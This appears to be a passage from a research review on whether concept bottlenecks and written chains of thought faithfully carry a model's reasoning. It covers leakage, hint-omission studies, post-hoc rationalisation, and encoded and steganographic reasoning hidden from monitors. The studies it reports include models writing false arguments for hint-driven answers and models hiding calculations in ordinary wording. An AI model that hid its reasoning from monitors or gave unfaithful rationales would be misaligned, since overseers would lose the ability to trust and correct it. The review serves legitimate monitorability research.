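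Kalampalikis and colleagues measure reliance on the concepts with a method from game theory that divides a joint result among its contributors. A channel's importance is the average of what it adds to prediction on its own and what it adds when the other channel is already present. Concept Channel Importance is the concepts' share of the total, and they recommend keeping it above 0.5. More dropout raised this share. It also made interventions more effective, because correcting a concept has little effect on a model that barely uses its concepts. On the bird data, a dropout rate of 0.8 kept the share above 0.5 with only about a tenth of the concepts. At a rate of 0.1, the share fell below 0.5 once roughly 40% of the concepts were removed.

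A model can rely heavily on its side channel even when the concepts' share of importance is above one half. Suppose a model scores 47 percentage points above guessing with the concepts alone, 40 with the side channel alone and 82 with both. The concepts add 47 points on their own and 82 − 40 = 42 when added to the side channel, so their importance is the average, 44.5. The side channel adds 40 points on its own and 82 − 47 = 35 when added to the concepts, so its importance is 37.5. The concepts' share is 44.5/82, or 0.54, so the model passes the test even though it loses 35 points without its side channel.

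Dropout trains a model to work without the side channel, but does not discourage it from using the channel when it is available. That may be why CREAM stayed as accurate as an ordinary network when its concepts were incomplete, even at dropout rates close to 1, which surprised Kalampalikis and colleagues. Debot and Marra tried a similar form of dropout on another side-channel model. It raised their independence score only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, and by less than their direct penalty did.

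### The argument for benign leakage

All these methods try to confine the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a good model often needs it, and sorts the complaints against leakage into three kinds. The first is that interventions become unreliable, as they did with the clothing concepts. The second is that a person who reads the concepts can no longer reconstruct the prediction. The third is that the model may be unsafe, because the extra information may include accidental cues that fail when conditions change.

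Espinosa Zarlenga answers the first two worries and accepts the third, reliance on accidental cues, as legitimate, but says it applies to neural networks in general. That is true, though it understates the purpose of a concept layer. If a model can use only named concepts, a reader has some chance of noticing an accidental cue, but the reader cannot inspect cues that pass through an unnamed channel.

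The case for leakage starts from incompleteness, since only a model that obtains the missing information elsewhere can be as accurate as the input allows. Leakage is benign, on Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, when it supplies the missing information without interfering with the concepts. The definition divides the representation of each concept i into a part C̄_i, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual part R_i. R stands for all the residual parts together, C_−i for all the true concepts except the one in question, and Ĉ_−i for the model's representations of those other concepts. Two conditions must hold approximately:

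- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual contains everything that the input adds to the concepts about the label.
- Localization: I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_−i). The part that an intervention overwrites is as informative about the label, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept is given the other true concepts.

The four-bird example shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose the residual records only whether a bird is the first or second species of its pair. It adds the bit that wing colour leaves out, so it is sufficient. The wing concept also adds a bit to the residual, as the true concept does, so the concept is localized. Now suppose the residual records the species itself. It still supplies the missing bit, so it is sufficient, but the wing concept adds nothing to it, so localization fails. A model with this residual can make its predictions without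 using the concept.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

The notation C := c means that the true value replaces every concept in the bottleneck before the label predictor runs. L_int is therefore the label loss under full intervention. With a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest value it can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and the residual are known,

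H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data determine H(Y|C), so the network can lower the loss further only by raising I(Y;R|C), which brings C and R together closer to being sufficient for Y.

Bringing the loss to zero does not ensure localization, because either residual in the bird example does so, including the one that makes the concept redundant. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the loss gives no direct guarantee, but expects localization because neural networks tend to find simple solutions first. During training under full intervention, the true wing colour is already in the bottleneck, and using it is simpler than computing it again from the image and storing it elsewhere.

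One experiment gives this idea some support. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network without any concept loss and assigned one internal unit to each of 22 bird concepts. During training, L_int replaced the values of those units with true concept values. The network learned to respond to interventions on the units, and the values it produced for them came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

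### How interventions fare in different models

Whether leakage ruins interventions depends on where the information sits and how training treated it. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds using 22 concepts, from only 7 of the 28 groups of attributes. One design that held up well was the concept embedding model. For each concept, it computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention chooses between them. Because both vectors come from the image, the extra information survives the intervention. Training also intervenes on each concept a quarter of the time, which partly reproduces the effect of L_int.

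| Model and concepts | Where the extra information sits | Effect of supplying correct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Soft joint model, 8 clothing concepts (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | Concept values | Accuracy falls from 91% to about 60% |
| Soft sequential and joint models, complete concepts (Havasi and colleagues) | Concept values | Accuracy deteriorates |
| Hard model with latent concepts, incomplete concepts (Havasi and colleagues) | Latent concepts | Accuracy rises |
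| Embedding model with interventions in training, 22 bird concepts (Espinosa Zarlenga) | Concept vectors | Accuracy rises |
| Model with 500 unnamed units, 22 bird concepts (Espinosa Zarlenga) | Unnamed units | Little or no gain |
| The same model with L_int (Espinosa Zarlenga) | Unnamed units | Accuracy rises strongly |

Havasi and colleagues added latent concepts to a hard model that predicts its concepts one after another. Despite this side channel, interventions worked about as well as in a model trained on every concept. This may be because the label predictor learns from true concept values together with latent values from the image, which amounts to training under full intervention.

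The results for soft models are less consistent. With all 112 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that interventions improved every leaky design, though some improved much less than a strict model. Havasi and colleagues found that interventions made sequential and joint soft models worse on the same photographs. The two studies used different networks. They may also have inserted different numbers for "present" and "absent", and soft models are sensitive to those numbers.

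Training with L_int cannot preserve information that an intervention overwrites. Espinosa Zarlenga also tested a dataset of animal photographs using only 9 of its 85 concepts. A joint soft model trained with L_int started out more accurate than a strict model, but lost accuracy as correct concept values replaced its predictions, because those predictions held the extra information that had made it more accurate.

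### The 22-concept experiment and its limits

Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is a model with the same 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units, trained with L_int. Espinosa Zarlenga compares it with a strict model that has no side channel and whose label predictor trains only on true concepts.

The leaky model named the right species 73.3% of the time and the strict one 47.6%. They recognised the concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Both label predictors are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga also compared their weights by counting how many of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models. The average was 4.31. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a leaky model without L_int shared only 2.01 with the strict one. The leaky model's label predictor has 522 inputs, so chance alone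 would give an overlap of about 0.05. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the strict model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too.

The overlap is evidence that L_int restored the concepts' place in the label predictor, but it is weaker evidence that the other 500 units do little. Many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the size of a weight depends on the scale of its unit, which training does not fix for unnamed units. Accuracy indicates the contribution of these units more directly. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected. The additional accuracy must come from information outside the named concepts.

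Espinosa Zarlenga grants that the concepts then only partly explain the prediction, but argues that the same is true of a strict model whose concepts are incomplete, so a designer may as well choose the more accurate model. This argument conflates explaining the bird's true species with explaining the model's answer. In the strict model, 22 concepts are not enough to determine the species, but they do determine the answer. Anyone with the concept values and the weights can recompute that answer, even when it is wrong. In the leaky model they would also need 500 numbers that nobody can interpret. The leaky model is clearly better for a user who wants the best guess and a way to supply hints. For someone who has to establish why the model made a particular prediction, the strict model has the advantage that its predictions can be traced entirely to the concepts, though its accuracy is 26 percentage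 points lower.

Interventions with correct values cannot show how far the leaky model relies on its concepts. If accuracy rises, the output responds to the concepts, but the unnamed units may still carry concept information. In the bird models of Zabounidis and colleagues, the label predictors were also trained on true concepts together with a residual, which for this architecture is the same as L_int. Correct concepts raised the untreated model's accuracy from 79% to 93%, a respectable result by the usual standard. Random concepts lowered it only from 79% to 75%, so the preference for simple solutions had not kept concept information out of the residual.

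That finding may not carry over to Espinosa Zarlenga's model, which uses a different network and combines L_int with the ordinary joint loss. But its intervention curves use correct concept values, so they would look much the same whether or not the 500 units duplicate the concepts. Setting the concepts to random values would distinguish the two cases. Cutting the units off from the image, as Debot and Marra do, would show how many individual predictions depend on the units.

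Correcting a concept also leaves the unnamed units unchanged. If one of them responds to the water behind a bird and pushes the model towards the wrong species, a person can fix every named concept and still get the wrong answer. Espinosa Zarlenga met a related problem on a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 pictures of each, where unnamed units can easily memorise the training pictures. Espinosa Zarlenga addressed this by disabling 75% of those units at random during training, in addition to using L_int.

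## Does written reasoning carry everything the answer depends on?

Written reasoning may not carry everything the answer depends on, because an ordinary language model can still use the question when it produces the answer. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state and updates it in every layer, using an operation called attention to bring in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, which is then fed into the first layer.

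Information can travel from the question to the answer by three paths:

- On the direct path, attention carries information from the question's tokens straight to the answer's.
- On the hidden-state path, the information passes through the hidden states at the reasoning tokens without appearing in the words.
- On the written path, the question affects which words the model writes, and those words affect the answer.

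The direct and hidden-state paths are side channels that every standard transformer has, but they can support only limited step-by-step work. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that hidden states pass information only to later tokens and higher layers, and only a written token brings a result back to the first layer. A model with 60 layers can therefore do a calculation that needs up to 60 layers in sequence without passing it through a written token, but a calculation that needs 600 must pass through at least nine.

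Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count it in elementary operations, and for Google's Gemma 3 models they calculate at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These are upper bounds on what the architecture allows, and a trained model may use much less.

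*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that this depth has grown slowly in open-weight models. Looped transformers could change that, because they run the same layers several times before writing a token, so doubling the loops doubles the depth. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

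### Closing the side channels

The text becomes a real bottleneck if a fresh model answers from it without seeing the question, as in Viteri and colleagues' design. In another design, the model writes a program and an ordinary interpreter runs it to produce the answer.

Even then, the text may not contain the reasons for the answer. A model could settle on "7.2%" by some unstated route and write a program that only prints "7.2%". The answer would depend entirely on the program, but the program would not show how the model reached it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls reasoning post-hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion is fixed, and notes that such designs may not prevent it.

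### Editing the text and watching the answer

Lanham and colleagues tested how far a 175-billion-parameter model relied on its reasoning text. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. After each chain, they asked the model for the single most likely answer.

The truncation test cuts the written reasoning after each sentence and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. Removing all the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. The model could usually answer those science questions correctly directly from the question, scoring between 82% and 96% without any reasoning. On AQuA, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

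If deleting sentences from the written reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, those sentences were unnecessary. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because deleting a sentence removes both its words and the hidden states at those words, and the test cannot show which of these the answer depended on.

Inserting a mistake into the written reasoning can show whether the model relies on that reasoning or directly on the question. Another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%. The model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, even though the correct figure was still in the question. 6% was not among the choices, and the model picked 4.67%.

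The answer changed about half the time on AQuA and 7% of the time on the easiest science questions, averaged over the positions where the mistake fell. An unchanged answer does not prove that the answer didn't depend on the text, since the model may have corrected the error in later sentences.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain of thought with a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been. This filler removes the words but leaves the model extra positions at which to compute hidden states, so it tests whether those hidden states help on their own. Accuracy did not rise on any task. In 2023, this suggested that extra computation did not help models without informative words.

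### What current models can do without writing

Later models do benefit from filler. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. The models had to answer at once, either with no filler or after the numbers from 1 to 100. These are the accuracies for five of them:

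| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The columns without filler matter most to anyone relying on the reasoning text. GPT-5.5 solved nearly every problem without writing a step, so its reasoning text on such problems could contain anything without affecting the answer. But Baherwani and colleagues could not insert text into GPT-5.5's replies and relied on the provider's setting to turn off its reasoning.

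The gain from filler does not directly measure hidden reasoning. In one test on the open model Qwen3-235B, filler improved multiplication even when attention from the filler to the question was blocked, so the model could not have been working on the problem at those positions. Filler can also change how a model behaves. Lists of animals or colours made a related model abandon the short answer format, which cut its accuracy to almost zero.

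Models still gain far more from written reasoning than from filler. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) finds that several frontier models do much better on mathematics, science and programming when they reason in text. It also finds that Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. The finding about Astra comes from reasoning the researchers induced it to write, which may differ from the private text it normally produces.

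### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another kind of experiment changes the question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the change. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises experiments in which researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular choice. Another put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. The researchers then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned the hint in cases where the model had used it.

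Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omission.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. A reader could predict the answer from such an argument but would not learn that the hint caused it.

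These experiments test whether the text mentions a known cause of the answer. They do not identify a side channel, because a hint can affect the answer through any of the three paths. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without reasoning, and Anthropic suggests that it may be harder for a model to omit its true reasons on tasks that require a chain of thought.

Young (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. On average, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the cases where their answer changed to match it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

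R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the judge accepted a broader range of statements as disclosure. Scores depend heavily on the judge. The 69.7% average came from using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models gave 82.6% for the same responses. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

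Disclosure also varied with the hint. Models mentioned an unauthorised answer key 79.4% of the time, but mentioned a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. The second rate may be low partly because some answers switched to the target by chance when the prompt changed, leaving no influence from the hint to disclose. The weakest hint, which only reordered the choices, moved 186 answers to the target. If 186 of the 650 switches after the earlier-conversation hint were also accidental, the disclosure rate among the rest would be about 50%.

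How often a person sees the hint mentioned also depends on which text they can read. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final replies. A user who sees only the reply misses most of these references.

### Arguments that fit the answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unstated causes of a model's answers without planting any. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that ask for the same comparison in opposite orders, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. One pair involves the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is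 south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of these, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.

Each chain of thought can look reasonable by itself. The pattern across a pair suggests that a lean towards yes or no, set off by the form of the question, affected the answer and that the model then found arguments to fit. Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation. They counted a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean on questions of that type. The rates for some of the 15 models were:

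| Model | Pairs showing rationalisation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short extended reasoning | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the paper gave rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. The lowest rate is low partly because Claude, when given a short reasoning limit, often declined to answer for lack of information. With a much longer limit, it declined less often and sometimes made up reasons to answer yes or no.

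The hint experiments count only cases where a known cause changed R1's answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the many where R1 had no strong lean toward one answer. The resulting rates, 61% and 0.37%, therefore don't show how much more often R1 hides a cause in hinted answers than in ordinary ones.

A different wording might also lead a model to recall different facts, which would produce inconsistent answers without rationalisation. But in a typical model, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in 18% of the flagged pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly detect the lean in hidden states before the reasoning began. This suggests the wording influences the answer before the model writes anything, though it does not show which path carries that influence.

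### How much can a reader infer?

A reader may detect a cause that the text never names, for example when an argument changes direction without explanation. Tests of monitorability therefore measure what a reader, usually another language model, can infer from the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe three kinds of test, in which the reader judges whether researchers altered the prompt, which reasoning steps led to a correct answer, or whether the response has some property, such as a hidden flaw.

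According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, the web version of the paper by Sheffield and colleagues, says that the cause is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth playing a significant part.

### Omitting a cause and encoding one

Suppose a hint points to choice C, and a model answers C without mentioning the hint. Its written reasoning might support C on other grounds. A fresh model that reads only this reasoning would probably also answer C, so the text can account for the answer even though it omits the hint that caused it. If the reasoning supports B instead, the fresh model would answer B, and the hint must have reached the original answer through a side channel.

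The reasoning might also appear to support B while its wording encodes C. This is called encoded reasoning. A person would expect B, but a fresh copy of the same model might still recover C, because the text contains that information.

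## Can the wording of readable text hide reasoning?

Readable text can hide reasoning if a language model stores information in its choice among equally good phrasings and reads it back later. A human reader cannot see this information. Researchers have deliberately made models store a single intermediate result this way, but long hidden calculations have proved much harder to produce.

### Four behaviours that look alike

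Suppose a model's answer depends on an intermediate result, the number 102.

- In unfaithful reasoning, the text gives reasons other than the ones that produced the answer. The number 102 may not be in the text in any form, because the model worked it out in its hidden states. The contradictory arguments about the river and the salt flat that Arcuschin and colleagues found are of this kind.
- In a hidden message, someone gives the model the number 102 and the model records it in the wording of an ordinary letter. The model calculates nothing.
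- In illegible encoded reasoning, the model works out 102 in symbols or broken phrases that a person cannot follow, then continues from there. Anyone can see that the text is strange.
- In steganographic reasoning, the model writes an ordinary paragraph about gardening whose wording records 102, then reads the number back and continues the calculation.

Not all researchers define steganographic reasoning in the same way. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) call reasoning steganographic if a particular monitor cannot detect it and the model uses its exact words. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) also require the text to appear to be about something else.

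A correct answer after irrelevant text is not enough to show steganographic reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which Astra had to identify an official from a nickname while thinking about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A model can recall a name without writing anything down, so there is no reason to think the text about sunlight encoded the answer.

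Some models have produced illegible reasoning without being asked to. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* finds that DeepSeek R1 and two other models often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent reply. Accuracy dropped heavily when a model received only the legible parts, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But the paper finds no real correlation between illegibility and performance across many responses to the same question.

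Some of the strangeness may also come from how a provider runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the R1 test with a different provider and reports an average illegibility score of 2.30, down from 4.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% scored above 7 in the original test.

### How many bits a choice can carry

If a writer picks one of N phrasings and the reader can tell which one it was, the choice carries at most log₂ N bits. A choice between two phrasings can carry one bit, a choice among four can carry two, and a choice among 18 can carry about 4.17.

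A choice of phrasing carries the most information only if the writer uses all the phrasings equally often. Suppose a model normally uses one opening in 90% of its replies and another in 10%. A code that keeps these frequencies carries only 0.47 bits per reply. Using both openings equally often would raise this to one bit, but someone who compared the replies with the model's usual ones could notice the change.

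If a page has 40 places where either of two phrasings would do, and each choice is independent, the wording could carry 40 bits, enough to record a 12-digit number.

### A memory in the opening sentence

Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that a model could use its choice of wording as a memory. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in agreement with the user. The user revealed their politics only indirectly, by giving their year of birth and saying whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age.

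For example, a user born in 1950 who liked the president elected when they were 22 is probably conservative. To work this out, the model has to add 22 to 1950, recall that Richard Nixon, a Republican, won in 1972, and take into account that the user liked him. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not do this reliably without writing down its steps.

Roger and Greenblatt paired each of the 18 possible election years with a different opening sentence. They then trained the model on 2,000 examples in which the reply began with the sentence for the correct year, followed immediately by the answer. The opening sentence took the place of a written step such as "the election was in 1972", but a reader who did not know the pairing would see only an ordinary introduction.

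Across six training runs, the models that used the coded openings agreed with the user significantly more often on average than the models that answered directly, even though the model did not learn to use the code accurately in two of the runs.

The gain depended on matching the opening sentence to the election year. Roger and Greenblatt trained another model to begin with one of the same 18 sentences chosen at random, so its choice of sentence contained no information about the year. This model did no better than the models that answered directly, so the opening sentence did not help simply as filler.

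The control does not rule out that the year may have reached the answer through the hidden states at the opening sentence rather than through its words. Learning to choose the right sentence also taught the model to work out the year, which the control model never had to do. Replacing the sentence with the one for a different year would help separate these explanations, because a model that relies on the words should change its answer to match.

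Roger and Greenblatt designed the code themselves, so the experiment does not show that a model would invent one. It also involved only one hidden result, which the model had to record once and read once.

### Why training might produce a code

Training could favor coded reasoning when it rewards correct answers but penalizes some of the steps that lead to them. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that a visible step might lower the reward because it makes the reply too long or users do not expect it. A model trained to please users might earn more reward by working out their politics but be penalized for writing "this user is conservative, so I should agree". If the model needs that step, a coded version earns the reward without the penalty. CycleGAN's maps came to hide their signal for a similar reason.

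Reinforcement learning makes this more plausible because a model learns from text it has written. It can pick up habits that are rare in human writing if it happens to try them and they earn a reward. When Skaf and colleagues penalised certain words in reasoning that a model needed, the model replaced them with others that carried the same information. It also replaced related words that had never been penalised.

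A model may not learn to encode its reasoning even when training rewards it for doing so. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a training task in which encoded reasoning would have been the best strategy. Models earned a reward when their reasoning helped them reach the answer but looked inadequate to a monitor. They struggled to find that strategy, and some instead put part of their reasoning outside the section meant for it.

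Developers can reduce the incentive to hide reasoning by not grading the reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* repeats the company's commitment not to apply direct training pressure to the chains of thought of its frontier models. Indirect pressure can remain, for example if training favors shorter responses.

### Hidden messages are easier than hidden calculations

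Schulz and colleagues compared how easily models learn three of the four behaviours. For steganographic reasoning, a model had to answer an ordinary request while doing an unrelated calculation step by step and encoding each result in its answer. For hidden messages, the prompt supplied the results, so the model only had to encode them. For illegible reasoning, the model did the calculation in a strange notation and had no ordinary request to answer.

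One calculation was a running total, which a transformer can compute in its hidden states, so a correct written record does not prove that the model relied on it. The other was a shell game, in which the model has to track a ball hidden under one of five cups as the cups move. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer can track the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, so in a long enough game it has to write down the ball's position.

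Given instructions and examples but no further training, several frontier models accurately hid numbers supplied to them without raising a monitor's suspicion. Almost none could hide results they had to calculate. They recorded the first few correctly, then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out these early results internally and wrote them down, but never read them back. On the shell game, no model did better with hidden reasoning than with no written reasoning.

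They then used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a calculation with five steps and two possible results at each. It learned illegible reasoning almost immediately and hidden messages within about 100 training steps. Its accuracy with steganographic reasoning was still only 69% after 760 training steps. A model that recorded two results correctly and guessed the other three would average 70%. The errors fit this pattern, because the first result was correct and accuracy was near chance from the third onward.

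Reinforcement learning can fail simply because a model never stumbles on the right behaviour. Schulz and colleagues therefore also trained six models directly on correct examples. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy:

| Model | Running total, hidden message | Running total, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, hidden message | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
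|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | – | – |

When models learned steganographic reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did for hidden messages. They never needed more than 200 steps to learn illegible reasoning. The five failures to learn steganographic reasoning are less conclusive than they look, because the runs may have been too short. Qwen succeeded on the running total only after 20 times as many steps as it had needed for hidden messages. Two of the failed runs lasted only twice as long as the model had needed for hidden messages, and the other three lasted about ten times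 as long.

### When hiding a calculation becomes easy

Steganographic reasoning was much easier when the ordinary request was a knapsack problem, in which a model tries several ways of packing weighted items and keeps the best one. The model can try almost any packing, so its choice of which ones to try can carry information without making the answer worse.

GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to do this without further training. In a hidden 24-step calculation, it gave the correct final result 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote no steps and 50% for guessing. After about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen model went from chance to 100% accuracy on a nine-step version.

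In a more realistic version, only the correct final result earned a reward. The smaller Qwen model stayed at chance, but a version with 397 billion parameters reached 100% by step 30. It also began to record every intermediate result correctly, although this earned no reward. The prompt had described the code, so the model only had to discover that using it helped.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because, in a single pass through its layers, a model must read back the last result, work out the next, encode it and write sensible text about something else. The model has less to do when it only hides a message, which requires no calculation, or when its reasoning can be illegible, so the text need not make sense. In the knapsack problem, the choices that carry the code take almost no extra work. This would explain the results, but the experiments did not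 test it directly.

Schulz and colleagues did test whether successful models relied on their hidden records, by changing one recorded result and letting the model continue. After the first three or four positions, no model returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, as a model that reads its own record would. Two produced results that fitted neither the original record nor the altered one. The researchers consider this good but not conclusive evidence that the models used their records, partly because an altered record is unlike anything in the models' training data.

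The 2023 experiment is consistent with these findings because GPT-3.5-Turbo had to store one result and use it once, whereas a long calculation requires a model to read and update its record repeatedly.

### A second test with stricter conditions

Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, found a similar gap by prompting models rather than training them. Five Claude and GPT models had to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes while appearing to answer an unrelated question. Karpov chose problems that each model could usually solve with ordinary written reasoning but not without it.

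A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was correct and a monitor noticed nothing. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote 400 meaningless tokens first. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the success rate never exceeded 11%, and it was zero in most of them.

Models did better when Karpov gave them the numbers to hide. Claude Opus 4.5 recorded every sequence of eight single digits correctly. In tests that also included longer numbers, it recorded 79% of the numbers correctly when a sequence had eight digits in total and 12% when it had 50.

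The success rates were low partly because some models refused to hide anything or ignored the instruction. Karpov also compared hidden reasoning with meaningless tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with meaningless tokens and none only with hidden reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini solved 14 only with meaningless tokens and 11 only with hidden reasoning. The comparison favored meaningless tokens because a hidden solution did not count if the monitor noticed it.

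### What the evidence says about current models

Schulz and colleagues intend their results as an upper limit on what models can learn, because they made the task easier than it would be in practice. They supplied codes and examples, and the calculations were far simpler than the planning a model might conceal. But they used their most powerful methods on models below the frontier, and in the knapsack tests the more capable models did better. An easier code may also exist, although letting models design their own did not help. Ordinary work can also resemble the knapsack problem. For example, a programmer chooses many variable names, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to such choices.

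The most direct evidence about a frontier model comes from tests that OpenAI published in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while working on a programming task. OpenAI chose problems for which Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Neither model could solve them undetected. Astra solved some problems that Sol mostly failed, but a monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and did always noticed the mathematics.

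OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide reasoning that it needs to write down. However, the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics. The result shows that Astra left visible signs of its work, but a monitor without those instructions might have missed them.

Schulz and colleagues offer three possible reasons why nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a deployed model. Training may give little reward for it, models may lack control over their chains of thought, or the skill may be too hard to learn. Lack of control is now a weaker explanation. In OpenAI's earlier study, no frontier model followed instructions about the style or content of its chain of thought more than 15.4% of the time. But Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Control still declines as the reasoning gets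 longer, and writing in lowercase on request is much easier than hiding a calculation.

Steganographic reasoning may also become easier. The UK AI Security Institute estimated how long a person would need for the competition mathematics problems that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra's may be too high if its training data included some of the problems. If steganographic reasoning is hard because it requires too much work in a single pass, it may be easier for a model that can do more in each pass. Such a model would also need to hide reasoning in text less often, because it could do more without writing anything.

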